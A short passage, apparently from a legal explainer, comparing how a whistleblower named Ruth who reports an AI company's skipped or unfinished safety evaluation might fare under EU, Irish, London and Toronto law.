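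She may not have to argue that the model is dangerous. If the parent published a safety report stating that it had completed the test, she could compare that statement with the records and report a possible breach of consumer or securities law. Skipping an evaluation that Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires is also a breach, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

Irish law uses the same words about endangering health or safety, so an Irish judge would face the same question about small chances of disaster. But it presumes that Ruth's disclosure is protected until someone proves otherwise, so if the evidence about the model is evenly balanced, she should win in Dublin but could lose in London. In Toronto, she would have to persuade a judge that the risk was serious enough to outweigh her promise of confidentiality, and the company could argue that an unfinished test proves nothing.
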